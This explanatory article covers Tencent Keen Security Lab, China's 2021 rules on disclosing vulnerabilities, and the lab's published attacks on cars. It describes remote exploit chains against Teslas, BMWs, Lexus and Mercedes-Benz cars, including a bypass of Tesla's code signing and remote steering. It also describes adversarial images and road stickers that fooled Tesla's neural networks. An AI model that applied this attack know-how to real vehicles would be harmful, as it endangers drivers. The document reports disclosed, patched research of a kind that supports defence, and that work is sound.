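# Tencent Keen Security Lab and its attacks on Tesla Autopilot

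## What is Keen Security Lab, and what may it disclose under Chinese law?

Keen Security Lab (科恩实验室) is a security research team inside Tencent, the Chinese internet company. In March 2019 it reported that small stickers on the road could cause a Tesla Model S to steer into the oncoming lane while using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, the lab's paper, includes Tesla's reply that this was not a real-world concern because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes.

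By then the lab had been hacking Teslas for about three years, and it routinely told the company how before telling the public. Since September 2021, a Chinese regulation has governed whom researchers may tell about a security flaw, and when.

### From KeenTeam to Tencent

The lab grew out of KeenTeam, a group of Shanghai hackers who made their name at Pwn2Own. This contest began in 2007 at the CanSecWest security conference, and entrants have to break into widely used software or phones through previously unknown flaws, according to a Zhejiang University notice (2016) about two of its people who had won with the lab. An attack on stage usually takes a minute or two but follows weeks or months of research, as the journalist Dennis Fisher pointed out in Vice's *Meet the Keen Team*.

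At the 2014 contest KeenTeam broke into Apple's Safari browser in 20 seconds and Adobe Flash on Windows 8.1 in 15 seconds, according to The Hacker News' *The Keen Team* (2014). Lv Yiping, a co-founder and the chief operating officer of the team's parent company, KEEN, then told a Chinese newspaper that half the members had been top scorers in the national college entrance examination, half had studied mathematics and half came from Microsoft. Another co-founder, James Fang, had also worked at Microsoft and specialised in flaws in the core of Android and Linux, according to his Black Hat conference biography, *Jiahong (James) Fang*. KEEN also ran GeekPwn, a hacking contest for smart devices. In a press release for GeekPwn, KEEN described itself as the first Asian team to win prizes at Pwn2Own.

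In January 2016 the team became Keen Security Lab of Tencent. It counted eight Pwn2Own titles by that year. Together with another Tencent team, it also won the 2016 Master of Pwn title, which goes to the entrant with the most points. That autumn it won the mobile edition in Tokyo, with 45 points and $215,000 in prize money. One of the winners was still an undergraduate. Wu Shi, who came to head the lab, was nominated in 2015 for a lifetime achievement award at the Pwnies, the security industry's annual awards.

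Tencent wanted to use the lab's results in its own products, and it saw research on connected devices and cars as part of its "Connect Everything" strategy. The lab says it began working on cars in 2015. Its first remote attack on a Tesla became public in 2016, followed by attacks on BMW, Lexus and Mercedes-Benz cars.

In March 2017, half a year after the lab's first Tesla hack, Tencent disclosed in a US securities filing that it had bought 5% of Tesla for about $1.78 billion. It is unclear whether Tencent still holds the stake. Tesla has since issued enough new shares to push an unchanged holding below 5%, the level at which US rules require large shareholders to report, so Tencent could have sold its shares later without the sale appearing in such filings. The lab published some of its most damaging findings on Tesla in 2018 and 2019, which suggests that the investment did not keep it quiet.

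Much of the lab's more recent published work deals with the difficulty of understanding compiled software rather than with cars. Anyone who takes apart a device will find that its software is compiled, meaning that a program has turned the human-readable source code into machine instructions, and most of the names and comments that would explain it are gone. Products also reuse large amounts of open-source code, so when someone finds a flaw in an open-source library, the owners of a compiled product may not know whether their product has it.

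*BinaryAI* (Jiang, An and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for this, which the lab built with the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. The tool matches functions in a compiled program to functions in known source code. A neural network turns each function into a list of numbers, so that the compiled and source versions of the same function should get similar lists, and the tool looks for the closest matches. Tencent Security Keen Lab's *BinaryAI* describes the software as a neural search engine for binaries. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) published a related paper in July on telling whether two pieces of compiled code are similar. Three of the lab's researchers, including Wu Shi, wrote it with university partners.

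### Telling the maker first

The lab describes its practice with makers as "responsible disclosure", now more commonly called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker, the maker prepares a fix, and the details are then made public. This is meant to keep attackers from learning of the flaw while users are still exposed to it.

The prospect of publication gives a maker a reason to fix a flaw quickly, but *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022) shows that deadlines vary. Google's researchers give a maker ninety days and then publish even without a fix, with some leeway if one is nearly ready. They allow only seven days for a flaw that attackers are already using. HackerOne, a company that passes reports from researchers to makers, sets a final deadline of 180 days in its public programmes.

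According to the timeline on the *Keen Security Lab Blog*, the lab reported its findings on Mercedes-Benz cars to the manufacturer, Daimler, on 24 December 2020. Daimler confirmed them within about three weeks and began to roll out new fixes at the end of January. The lab published its report in May 2021. For Lexus, it published only a brief account in March 2020, because Toyota was still working on countermeasures.

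### The curb on foreign contests

For some years Chinese researchers could also take the flaws they found to hacking contests abroad. *China's Offensive Cyber Ecosystem* (2024), a report from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, puts the Chinese share of Pwn2Own prize money at 13% in 2014 and 79% in 2019. The 2019 date is hard to reconcile with the report's account, in which the government began barring Chinese researchers from foreign contests after this rise, in 2018.

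Scott and colleagues also date the ban to 2018. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, place it in 2017 and attribute it to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. All three accounts cite press reports rather than a published order, so the ban's exact terms remain uncertain. The thinking behind it is clearer from Cary and Del Rosso's quotation of the chief executive of Qihoo 360, a large Chinese security company, who called software flaws "important strategic resources" that should stay in China.

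Whatever its terms, the restriction did not stop the lab from presenting research abroad. In August 2018, at the Black Hat conference in the United States, it presented a remote attack on the computer that runs Tesla's Autopilot driver assistance. Tesla had already fixed the flaws. That may be why the talk was acceptable when a contest entry, which uses unfixed flaws, was not, although no official explanation confirms this.

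### The 2021 regulation

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published a first draft of rules on vulnerabilities in June 2019, which DigiChina's *Chinese Rules for Managing Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Published in Draft Form* (2019) translated. MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) issued the final regulation on 12 July 2021, and it took effect on 1 September 2021. It covers "network products", which include both hardware and software.

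Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, went through the duties group by group for the law firm Han Kun:

| Who | Main duties | Fine for the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Makers and other providers of network products | Verify and fix the flaw; file it with MIIT within two days; warn users and suppliers; keep a channel open for reports | CNY 50,000 to 500,000 |
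| Network operators | Verify and repair flaws in their own systems promptly; keep a channel open for reports | CNY 10,000 to 100,000, or up to 1,000,000 for critical infrastructure |
| Those who look for flaws, collect them or publish them | Prevent leaks; hold back publication until the maker has acted; publish the remedy together with the flaw | CNY 10,000 to 100,000 |

The authorities first issue a warning and order the organisation to correct the violation. If it refuses or serious harm results, they fine the organisation and impose smaller fines on the people in charge. The maximum fine for a maker was worth about US$77,000 at the time, which is little for a carmaker. For a research group, the greater threat is probably that the authorities can close its website or revoke its business licence.

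The limits on publishing flaws apply to websites, the media, meetings and contests. A researcher who thinks it necessary to publish before a fix is available must assess the flaw jointly with the maker and report it to MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, which then take charge of any release. Nobody may publish tools made specifically for exploiting flaws, or deliberately exaggerate a danger. During major national events, publication requires the Ministry of Public Security's approval.

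Google gives makers ninety days to fix a flaw, but a Chinese researcher has no deadline to enforce and cannot simply publish if the maker never fixes it.

The regulation forbids anyone who looks for flaws to give unpublished information about them to overseas organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. Some summaries omit this exception. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, for example, describes a plain prohibition on disclosure to foreign entities. Keen's work on German, Japanese and American cars depends on the exception, which lets the lab report flaws to the carmakers.

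Accounts also differ on whether a researcher must report to the state. Schneier (2021), in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, wrote that anyone in China who finds a vulnerability must tell the government. USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, likewise wrote in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) that companies and researchers must hand over everything they discover. Duan and Xie's table assigns the two-day reporting duty only to the product's provider. The regulation encourages but does not require outsiders who find a flaw to report it to the provider and to MIIT and other state databases. The lawyers' narrower reading is the more reliable guide to the text because they set out each group's duties separately.

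Chinese companies may face stricter expectations in practice than the regulation's text sets out. In November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found a severe flaw in Log4j, open-source software that a huge number of programs use to record their activity. Chen followed standard coordinated disclosure by reporting it privately to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. A month later MIIT suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company had not told the ministry promptly. Scott and colleagues could not establish whether MIIT relied on the new regulation or on its contract with Alibaba, but an anonymous source told them the contract was more likely. Either way, the suspension gives Chinese companies that want to stay on good terms with the ministry a reason to report more than the regulation requires.

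If the lab finds a new vulnerability in a Tesla, it may tell Tesla but not a foreign university or the organiser of a foreign contest, and it must not disclose it publicly until Tesla has acted. If Cary and Del Rosso are right that the reporting duty binds every company doing business in China, Tesla would have two days to report the flaw to MIIT, so the ministry would learn of it even if the lab never reported it there.

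### Who else sees the reports

Critics worry about that last step because a flaw is most useful to an attacker before the fix is out, and most fixes take far longer than two days. A filing must give the product's model and version, the flaw's technical characteristics and the harm it could do. According to SESEC, MIIT's platform passes the information straight on to other state bodies, including the national computer emergency centre.

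Cary and Del Rosso found that the emergency centre runs a database whose partners can see reports submitted to MIIT. Those partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and a company that has worked as a contractor for the Chinese military. Cary and Del Rosso also cite Microsoft, which reported in 2022 that Chinese state groups were using more zero-days (flaws that have no fix yet) and thought the regulation was a likely cause. They caution that less than a year of data is not enough to establish a trend.

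The evidence about contests is firmer. In February 2024 someone leaked the internal files of i-SOON, a Chinese contractor that hacked foreign governments for the state. According to *China's Offensive Cyber Ecosystem*, the files outline how security agencies collected flaws submitted to the Tianfu Cup, a domestic hacking contest, and sent them to provincial branches, which forwarded them to contractors for use in operations.

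There is also a reasonable case for the rules. Much of the regulation follows the usual practice of coordinated disclosure: makers have to accept reports, fix flaws and warn their customers, and researchers have to wait for the fix before publishing. Schneier, an American cryptographer and critic of state surveillance, thought the rules only block the trade in cyber-arms and leave researchers free to inform makers, including foreign ones. Other governments also keep flaws secret; American agencies, for example, decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process whether to disclose a flaw.

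The comparison with the American process is limited, because that process covers flaws that government agencies found or bought themselves, while the Chinese regulation covers flaws that private researchers found and reported to manufacturers. The critics are right about early access, which follows directly from the two-day deadline. They have less evidence about what happens to any particular flaw afterwards.

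The regulation was still in place in 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* lists it as in force since September 2021, and Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) count it as current law in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for practising lawyers. Neither mentions an amendment. The Cybersecurity Law, which ranks above the regulation, has changed, and NIAID's *Cybersecurity Law* is a translation of the version dated 1 January 2026.

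### Has the regulation changed what the lab publishes?

The lab's Tesla reports of 2016 to 2019 all predate the regulation, whose first draft appeared three months after the sticker report. Most of the reports would probably have been allowed under it, since Tesla had fixed the vulnerabilities before the lab described them. The sticker report might not have been, because Tesla saw nothing that needed fixing. If the authorities counted a misled neural network as a security vulnerability, a lab bound by today's rules might have had to wait indefinitely for a fix. It is unclear from the published summaries of the regulation whether they would.

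The newest post on the lab's English blog is the Mercedes-Benz report of May 2021, although the site's files were updated as late as December 2025. The lab has not explained the gap, and the regulation may not be the cause, since it came out two months after that post. The lab's turn towards software analysis would look the same whether the cause was law, business or the interests of the staff. Scott and colleagues counted the credits that software makers give to people who report flaws, and found no dramatic effect on Chinese researchers in general. National regulations did make a difference in some circumstances, but it was smaller and less consistent than they had expected.

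### Control units, lane lines and adversarial examples

A modern car contains dozens of electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that each run a function such as steering, braking or the gateway between networks. They exchange short messages over a shared network called the CAN bus. Every unit on the bus receives every message, but classic CAN does not verify who sent it, so an intruder who controls one unit can often impersonate another unit. Carmakers therefore divide the network. In the Lexus that the lab examined, a central gateway separated the entertainment system from the chassis and the engine.

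Autopilot is Level 2 driver assistance on a scale from 0 to 5, which means it steers and controls speed while a human remains responsible at all times. Its Autosteer function keeps the car in its lane. A neural network trained on many pictures of roads estimates where the lane markings are from the pixel values of a camera image. Software turns that estimate into a line on the road ahead, and the car steers by it. The network responds to anything that resembles the lane markings in its training pictures, even if it isn't paint.

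An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, so that a neural network gives a wrong output. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy of Google published the best-known one in 2014. Their network recognised a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. They calculated whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error, then shifted every value by the same tiny amount in the direction that would. The new picture looks the same to a person, but the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

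The Google researchers altered a digital file, whereas a physical adversarial attack alters objects in the world, such as a road surface, and has to keep working as the light, distance and camera angle change.

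## How did the lab take remote control of Teslas and break into other cars?

In September 2016 the lab announced that it could remotely control a Tesla Model S, whether the car was parked or moving. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Car Hacking Research* (2016) describes the car as unmodified and running Tesla's latest software. The attack relied on more than one flaw. The web browser on the centre screen could reach the internet, but several layers of protection separated it from the CAN bus, which carries the messages that work the brakes and doors.

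### From a Wi-Fi hotspot to the CAN bus

Tesla's workshops and charging stations offered a guest Wi-Fi network, and many customers' cars had stored its details so they could rejoin automatically. The lab set up a hotspot that imitated this network. If a car joined it while its browser was open, the hotspot sent the browser to a page the lab had prepared. *Free-Fall*, the lab's later paper on the attack, suggests that a phishing link or a mistyped web address could do the same over the mobile network, but it does not report testing this.

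The page used two flaws in the browser. One was from 2011 and still worked because the browser was so old. KeenTeam, the lab's predecessor, had discovered this flaw, which let a web page read parts of the computer's memory that should have been off limits. The other flaw was in the code that sorts lists. A page could make a list move to a new place in memory during sorting, and the browser would keep writing to the old place. Together, the flaws let the lab run its own program inside the browser.

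That program could do little at first, because a Linux security feature called AppArmor restricted what the browser could access. But the screen ran an old version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and Tesla had not fixed a well-known flaw from 2013. The flaw meant that the kernel sometimes let a program read or write memory without checking that it was allowed to. The lab used this flaw to gain root access, or full administrative control of the computer, and switched AppArmor off.

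The gateway still stood between the screen and the CAN bus and let through only certain commands. The lab got past it by replacing its software. The gateway verified new software only with a checksum, a number calculated from a file's contents. A checksum reveals accidental damage but not tampering, because anyone who alters the file can calculate a new one. With the lab's software installed, the gateway would send any message to any of the car's CAN buses, even during a drive.

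The altered gateway could also block messages. For example, the boot normally stays shut at high speed because the gateway passes on messages about the car's speed, but Nie and his co-authors found that they could block these messages and open it. They also switched the electronic stability program, a Bosch control unit, into the mode that workshops use to load new software. The unit stopped sending messages, the speed on the driver's display froze, and the car lost power assistance for steering and brakes. A driver could still steer and brake, but with more effort.

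In the lab's video, according to Wccftech's *Hackers Successfully Hijack Tesla Model S to Remotely Control the Vehicle*, the researchers operated the sunroof, displays, door locks and seats of a parked car. While a car was moving, they switched on the wipers, opened the boot and folded the mirrors, and they applied the brakes from 12 miles away. The 12 miles is probably the distance between the car and the person giving the command, since the hotspot the lab used to break in had to be within Wi-Fi range of the car.

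Tesla told Reuters that the risk to its customers was "very low" because the attack worked only while the browser was in use and the car was close to a malicious hotspot, according to Fortune's *Tesla Fixes Security Bugs After Claims of Model S ‘White Hat’ Hack* (2016). Tesla also claimed that the driver would have to join the hotspot manually and then go to the infected page, according to a Wired article that Zeus News linked to. The lab disputed this with Elon Musk on Twitter. The lab's paper supports its position on joining the network, at least for cars that had stored the guest network. The browser did have to be open, but a driver waiting at a charging station might well be using it.

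### What code signing changed

Within 10 days of the lab's report, Tesla sent out a fix as an over-the-air update, which the cars received wirelessly. The update closed the flaws in the browser and the kernel. It also introduced code signing, which lets a device install only software signed with the maker's cryptographic key. Only Tesla has the key, so nobody else can produce a valid signature for altered software.

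JB Straubel, then Tesla's chief technical officer, told Wired that the company had been working on code signing for months and brought it forward because of the lab's attack. He did not consider the browser flaw the real issue. Browsers and kernels are large programs, and people keep finding flaws in them, so the next attacker would probably find another way onto the centre screen. In 2016 that attacker could then have followed the lab's remaining steps, because the gateway accepted anyone's software. With code signing, an attacker who controls the screen still has to find a way to get unsigned software past the gateway.

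Most control units are too small to verify signatures themselves, so Tesla had the gateway do it. The centre screen sends the gateway two files, an updater program and a package with the new software for the control units. The gateway checks the updater's signature and then runs the updater, which checks the software for each control unit before installing it.

Phones and PCs had used code signing for years, but it was still unusual in cars. The Jeep Cherokee that two American researchers hijacked on a motorway in 2015 did not have it. Charlie Miller, one of the researchers, thought their attack might have been possible even with code signing, but so much harder that they probably would not have tried. Josh Corman, a founder of the security group I Am the Cavalry, said large carmakers had resisted code signing partly because it would affect their many suppliers, dealers and independent mechanics.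 Tesla had more control over its parts and dealers.

Tesla also tightened the restrictions on the browser and later moved the screen to a much newer Linux kernel. Nie and colleagues thought this made a reliable attack on the kernel very hard to write.

### How the lab got past it in 2017

Ten months after the first announcement, Tencent Keen Security Lab's *New Car Hacking Research* (2017) reported that the lab had taken remote control of a Tesla again, using new flaws, and had bypassed the code signing. To show how many control units it could command at once, the lab made a Model X perform a light show by rewriting the instructions for the car's hidden "holiday show", in which its doors and lights move to music. The researchers also operated the brakes remotely, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Model X “holiday show” easter egg hacked by Chinese research group*.

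The lab explained the bypass at Black Hat in August 2018, in the slides *How we Remotely Compromised the Gateway, BCM, and Autopilot ECUs of Tesla*. It had entered through another browser flaw and a flaw in the kernel's handling of graphics memory. Tesla checked the update's signature at only one point, so the lab could get past the gateway without breaking any cryptography. The gateway verified an update file and then gave it a particular name. When the gateway restarted, its bootloader (the small program that starts everything else) tested only the checksum before running whichever file had that name.

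An attacker therefore needed to put an unsigned file on the gateway's memory card under the right name. Tesla had blocked the obvious ways of doing this, but two parts of the gateway's software read file names slightly differently. The lab found a name that one part did not recognise as forbidden and the other converted to the forbidden one.

The lab thought that fixing this by making the bootloader check signatures too would be risky and of little use. A failed bootloader update can leave a car unusable, and unless the chip itself verifies the software it starts, a flaw elsewhere in the gateway could still let an attacker in.

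The slides also show how the lab got from the centre screen to the Autopilot computer. The program that installs updates on this computer accepted commands from the car's internal network. One command, apparently meant for factory use, let the lab obtain a file containing an access code. That code also worked as a password for a service with root access.

According to the lab, this last flaw had existed for less than a month when Tesla fixed it in mid-2017. Tesla fixed the gateway and kernel flaws within days of the lab's report and had updated most of its active cars by late July. It also stopped using the access codes as passwords and prevented cars from going back to older software, because doing so would have reopened the flaws.

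### Steering a Tesla with a gamepad

The lab's March 2019 report went a step further, from breaking into the Autopilot computer to steering with it. The test car was a Model S 75 with software version 2018.6.1. (The wiper and lane attacks in the same report needed no break-in to the target car.)

In normal use, a program on the Autopilot computer turns the driver-assistance system's decisions into steering messages. A second chip sends these over the chassis CAN bus to the power steering unit. Each message contains the desired steering angle, a counter that goes up by one with each message, a code for the type of control and a checksum. The system also uses timestamps and a second CAN bus for redundancy. Because of these protections, the lab could not simply send forged messages alongside the genuine ones.

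The lab altered the running program that produces the genuine steering messages. Just before the program finished a message, the lab's code changed the steering angle. The message kept its real timestamp and counter, and the program calculated the checksum as usual, so the steering unit received a valid message with the wrong angle.

A researcher then steered the car with an ordinary gamepad. The gamepad sent its signals by Bluetooth to a phone, which converted them into steering messages. The Autopilot computer fetched these messages over Wi-Fi or the 3G mobile network, and it kept sending the phone the current steering angle so that the phone could calculate the next one.

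How much the lab could do depended on the driving mode:

- When the car was parked, it could steer without any limit.
- When the driver had just shifted from reverse to drive, it could steer at about 8 km/h. The Autopilot computer apparently treated this as automatic parking.
- At high speed under adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the car in front, it could again steer without limit.

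The report is less clear about driving without cruise control, where the lab writes only that it could compromise the steering wheel "by one chance". In its shorter online summary, the lab claims it could control the steering even when the driver has not activated Autopilot. Neither document includes a measurement of how hard a driver would have to hold the wheel to resist, which greatly affects the danger at high speed.

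Tesla replied that it had fixed "the primary vulnerability" with a security update in 2017 and released another in 2018, both before the lab reported this research. It also said it had never seen a customer affected by any of the work. But the lab's report included a script that gained root access to the Autopilot computer on version 2018.6.1, and it listed 2018.24 as the version with the fix, so the 2017 update had not fixed every vulnerability.

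The two accounts can both be true. Tesla may have meant the flaw in the 2017 attack, which it fixed that year, while the 2018 update closed the one in the script. But the lab had told Tesla about the 2017 attack at the time, so "before this group reported this research" can only refer to the later steering work, and Tesla did not fix everything without the lab's help. The report does not say when the lab disclosed the flaw that Tesla fixed in 2018.24, so it is unclear who found it.

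The lab's evidence also has a gap, because the script starts from inside the car's network. For the way in from outside, the report cites the earlier attack, which the lab had demonstrated on software from 2017. The gamepad test shows convincingly what an intruder can do after taking over the Autopilot computer. It is weaker evidence that someone could have reached that computer from outside in a fully updated car in 2018, and weaker still for March 2019, when the fix had been out for months.

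### BMW: a fake mobile network

Between January 2017 and February 2018, the lab examined four BMWs: an i3, an X1, a 525Li and a 730Li. The lab's *Experimental Security Assessment of BMW Cars* lists 14 flaws. Eight were in the head unit (the computer behind the dashboard screen), four were in the telematics box, which connects the car to BMW over the mobile network, and two were in the central gateway. BMW's press release, Urban's *First-ever BMW Group Digitalization and IT Research Award goes to Tencent Keen*, reports five attack scenarios over the mobile network and nine that required the attacker to be near the car or physically connected to it. The lab's table lists six remote flaws because it includes a Bluetooth flaw that could only make the head unit crash and restart.

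To attack over the mobile network, the lab set up a fake base station and jammed the real signal so the car would connect to the fake one. It could then text the car commands for BMW's remote services, such as unlocking the doors. BMW meant the car to fetch these commands over a secure internet connection, but the telematics box also accepted them by text, and the encryption keys were written into its software. Another flaw let the lab run its own code on the box without any action by the driver. Miller, the Jeep researcher, considered the combination of text messages and remote code execution the biggest result, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers hack BMW cars, discover 14 vulnerabilities* (2018).

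The lab sent diagnostic messages from the telematics box or the head unit. Workshops use these messages to test and adjust a car's control units. The gateway forwarded them to other parts of the car, and most control units acted on them even at normal driving speed. *0-days & Mitigations* (2019), a fuller paper by Cai, Wang and Zhang with contributions from two BMW engineers, reports that the lab could reset individual control units or the whole car, which made functions temporarily unavailable. Below 6 km/h, the lab could also move the driver's seat or fold its backrest forward. None of the paper's examples involves turning the wheel or applying the brakes. Cai, Wang and Zhang thought an attack from hundreds of metres away was technically possible, but the lab did its testing in a controlled environment.

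One of the BMW attacks that needed a cable resembles the Tesla bypass. The car's head unit checked the signature on a set of diagnostic commands before running them, and the lab swapped the commands in the short time between the two steps. In both cars, the lab could change the software after the check without breaking the signature.

BMW confirmed all the findings within two weeks. In mid-April 2018, about seven weeks after the report, it began changing the settings of affected cars remotely. The cars now block remote services by default. When a customer requests one, BMW's server turns on only that service over a secure connection and turns it off afterwards. Other fixes required a software update from a dealer or a USB stick. BMW gave the lab a research award, and in August 2019 BMW and the lab presented the work together at Black Hat.

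### Lexus: Bluetooth without pairing

The lab tested one Lexus, a 2017 NX300. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Assessment on Lexus Cars* (2020) describes two Bluetooth flaws in the entertainment unit. Both were in the steps before a phone and a car pair, so a nearby attacker could gain root access without the driver pressing anything. The unit had a filter to keep unexpected messages off the CAN bus, but the unit also updated the software that contained the filter. The lab replaced that software and sent diagnostic messages to the control unit for the car's body functions. It described the result only as "unexpected, physical actions".

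Toyota (2020), which owns Lexus, reproduced the attack and said that the attack did not control steering, braking or throttle. It considered a real attack unlikely because the attacker would need expert knowledge, a special tool and some time close to the car. The flaw also affected models other than the one tested. NVD's *CVE-2020-5551*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists five Lexus models, the Toyota Camry and the Toyota Sienna, built outside Japan between October 2016 and October 2019. Toyota fixed the cars still in production and offered owners of the others a software update.

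### Mercedes-Benz: lights and a sunshade

The lab studied MBUX, a Mercedes-Benz entertainment system that first appeared in the 2018 A-Class and later spread to the rest of the range. In eight months, the lab found five flaws, four of which could allow an attacker to run code remotely, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Find Exploitable Bugs in Mercedes-Benz Cars*. The researchers first broke into the head unit with physical access and then found a way to do it remotely. They could change the interior lighting, open the sunshade and put their own images on the screen, but they could not control the steering or brakes.

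Mercedes-Benz's telematics box resisted attack better than BMW's. The lab tried to hijack commands to the car by forcing the box onto an older type of mobile network, but Mercedes-Benz's protections stopped it. The lab did take over a chip inside the box and send any CAN message it liked, but Tencent Security Keen Lab's *Experimental Security Assessment of Mercedes-Benz Cars* (2021) specifies that it did this on a debug version. Mercedes-Benz (2021) also stressed that this was not a production unit.

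Mercedes-Benz thanked the lab and issued fixes. A later study on Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, built on the lab's report and examined parts of MBUX that the lab had mostly skipped, including the diagnostic functions and USB connections.

### Why did the lab get further with Tesla?

Teslas are the only cars on which the lab demonstrated control of braking or steering. This does not prove that Tesla had the worst security of the four makers, because the lab returned to Teslas several times over three years and published only one project on each of the other makers. In those other cars, it concentrated on entertainment systems, telematics boxes and gateways, and it did not report attacks on driver-assistance computers. An Autopilot computer is designed to send steering commands, so an intruder who controls it does not have to break into the steering unit.

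Tesla was also the quickest to repair its cars. It could replace the software of nearly any part over the air, including the gateway and the control units behind it, whereas BMW could change only settings remotely and needed dealers or USB sticks for the rest. In its first attack, the lab had used the same Tesla update system to install its own software on the gateway.

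## How did road stickers and a screen image mislead Tesla's neural networks?

The lab developed its wiper and lane attacks on its own Model S. With root access to the Autopilot computer, it could feed images to the neural networks and read their outputs. Using the attacks on another car doesn't require root access to it, because its cameras capture the picture on a screen or the stickers on the road. But an attacker would first need a car with the same networks to develop the attacks on.

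### Starting the wipers in dry weather

Automatic wipers usually rely on an optical sensor, which turns them on when raindrops on the windscreen reduce the light reflected back to it. Tesla used a camera instead. From software version 2017.50.3, a fisheye camera with a 120-degree view fed a neural network, which output a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the windscreen was to be wet. Another part of the software combined this score with the driver's sensitivity setting and other conditions to choose a wiper speed.

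Tencent Keen Security Lab started with the wipers because they involve much less software than lane keeping. The lab altered the vision program so it could replace the camera image just before the network processed it, then read the network's score. It counted an attack as successful if the score reached about 0.25.

The lab needed to raise the score with a small change to a dry image. The Google researchers who made the panda picture had worked out the effect of each pixel from their network's internal weights. Tesla's network was harder to inspect, because Tesla had converted the network's calculations to a more compact number format and some layers were proprietary compiled code. The lab therefore used only the network's inputs and outputs.

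One black-box method is to estimate the effect of each pixel by experiment. *ZOO* (2017), short for "zeroth order optimization", uses this formula:

effect of pixel i ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here f(x) is a measure of the network's output for image x, h is a small change in brightness, and eᵢ means that only pixel i changes. The attacker makes the pixel slightly brighter, then slightly darker, and compares the results, which takes two tests per pixel. A 1280 by 960 image has 1,228,800 pixels, and each test on the car took at least a second, so one full set of estimates would take at least 28 days, and an attack usually needs many sets.

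ZOO saves time by working on randomly chosen pixels, but *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a review of such attacks, still describes it as requiring a lot of computation. The lab found ZOO too slow. The lab also tried to train a substitute network that imitated Tesla's, since images that fool a copy often fool the original, but this was too slow as well.

The lab then turned to particle swarm optimization (PSO), a search method that tests whole images and doesn't need to measure the effect of each pixel. It generated 50 random noise patterns the size of the camera image, with values below 1,000 on a 16-bit scale, and tested each one on the car. Every pattern then moved towards the best version of itself so far and towards the best pattern that any of the 50 had found. For each pixel, the standard update is:

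v′ = w·v + c₁·r₁·(p − x) + c₂·r₂·(g − x)

x′ = x + v′

Here x is the pixel's current noise value and v is its previous change. p is the pixel's value in this pattern's best version, and g is its value in the group's best pattern. The weights w, c₁ and c₂ are fixed, while r₁ and r₂ are new random numbers between 0 and 1 that add some variety to the search.

For example, suppose a pixel has a noise value of 100 and last changed by 20, with p = 160 and g = 300. The lab's later lane experiments used w = 0.3 and c₁ = c₂ = 1. If both random numbers are 0.5, the new change is 6 + 30 + 100 = 136, and the pixel's noise value rises to 236.

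Each test takes one second, so a round of 50 patterns takes less than a minute. After several rounds, the best pattern had raised the score of a dry image from 0.0113 to 0.8204, and the researchers could hardly see the difference between the two images. They switched on the automatic wipers and uploaded the altered image, and the wipers started working very fast.

### From digital noise to a picture on a screen

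This attack still required access to the car's computer, because nobody can change every pixel of a camera image from outside. The lab then confined the noise to a patch, which could in principle be an object in front of the car. The score fell but stayed above the threshold. But the researchers could not reproduce the patch physically, partly because its shape and brightness were hard to control. Earlier physical attacks on road signs only had to alter the sign, whereas the wiper network detects water anywhere in the picture.

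The lab therefore ran its search for a misleading picture in the physical world. It placed a screen in view of the fisheye camera, displayed a picture, read the resulting score from the car and used that score to choose the next picture. Each test included the effects of the lens and the camera's limited resolution, so a picture that scored well would also work outside the computer.

The first pictures used salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white pixels). They hardly raised the score, perhaps because the camera could not capture such fine detail. The lab then switched to Worley noise, a computer-graphics technique that scatters points over an image and shades each pixel by its distance from the nearest point. The resulting textures resemble cells, stone or water. Showing such a picture on a TV had the same effect as sprinkling water on the windscreen. The lab tentatively suggested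 that this worked because the network responds mainly to texture.

The lab suggested that an attacker could put a screen by the road or on the back of the car in front, as many taxis in China carry advertising screens in the rear window. It did not report trying either. In the demonstration, the TV was directly in front of the windscreen, according to Tesla's reply on the lab's website.

### Erasing a lane line

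Tesla detected lane lines with one large network that also handled many other tasks. One of its outputs was a 640 by 416 grid of values, each giving the network's confidence that a lane line was at that point. Other software filtered out false detections and added the remaining lines to a map of the car's surroundings, which the controller used to steer. The lab did not analyse the controller in detail, because it expected that changing the detected lines would be enough to change the car's path.

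Keen Lab first tried to keep the network from detecting a real lane line. It added noise to a camera image, on and around the left lane line, because covering the line or blinding the camera would have worked without revealing anything about the network. Heavy noise made the line disappear from the network's output, while lighter noise had almost no effect.

Patches around the line also worked, both in the digital image and on a real road, where the car's display then showed only the right lane line. But the lab thought a driver would notice even the smallest patches that worked. It concluded that the lane detection was robust, and suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken or partly hidden lines.

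### Creating a fake lane

A network that can recognise a lane line from a few worn fragments might also mistake other marks for one. The lab added three tiny squares to a camera image, and the network detected a lane with high confidence. The researchers then put small stickers on the ground at an intersection without lane lines and let the Model S cross it with Autosteer on.

According to the lab, the car mistook the stickers for a continuation of the line on its right and ignored the real left line on the far side of the intersection. Halfway across, it mistook that left line, which separates the two directions of traffic, for its right line and drove into the oncoming lane.

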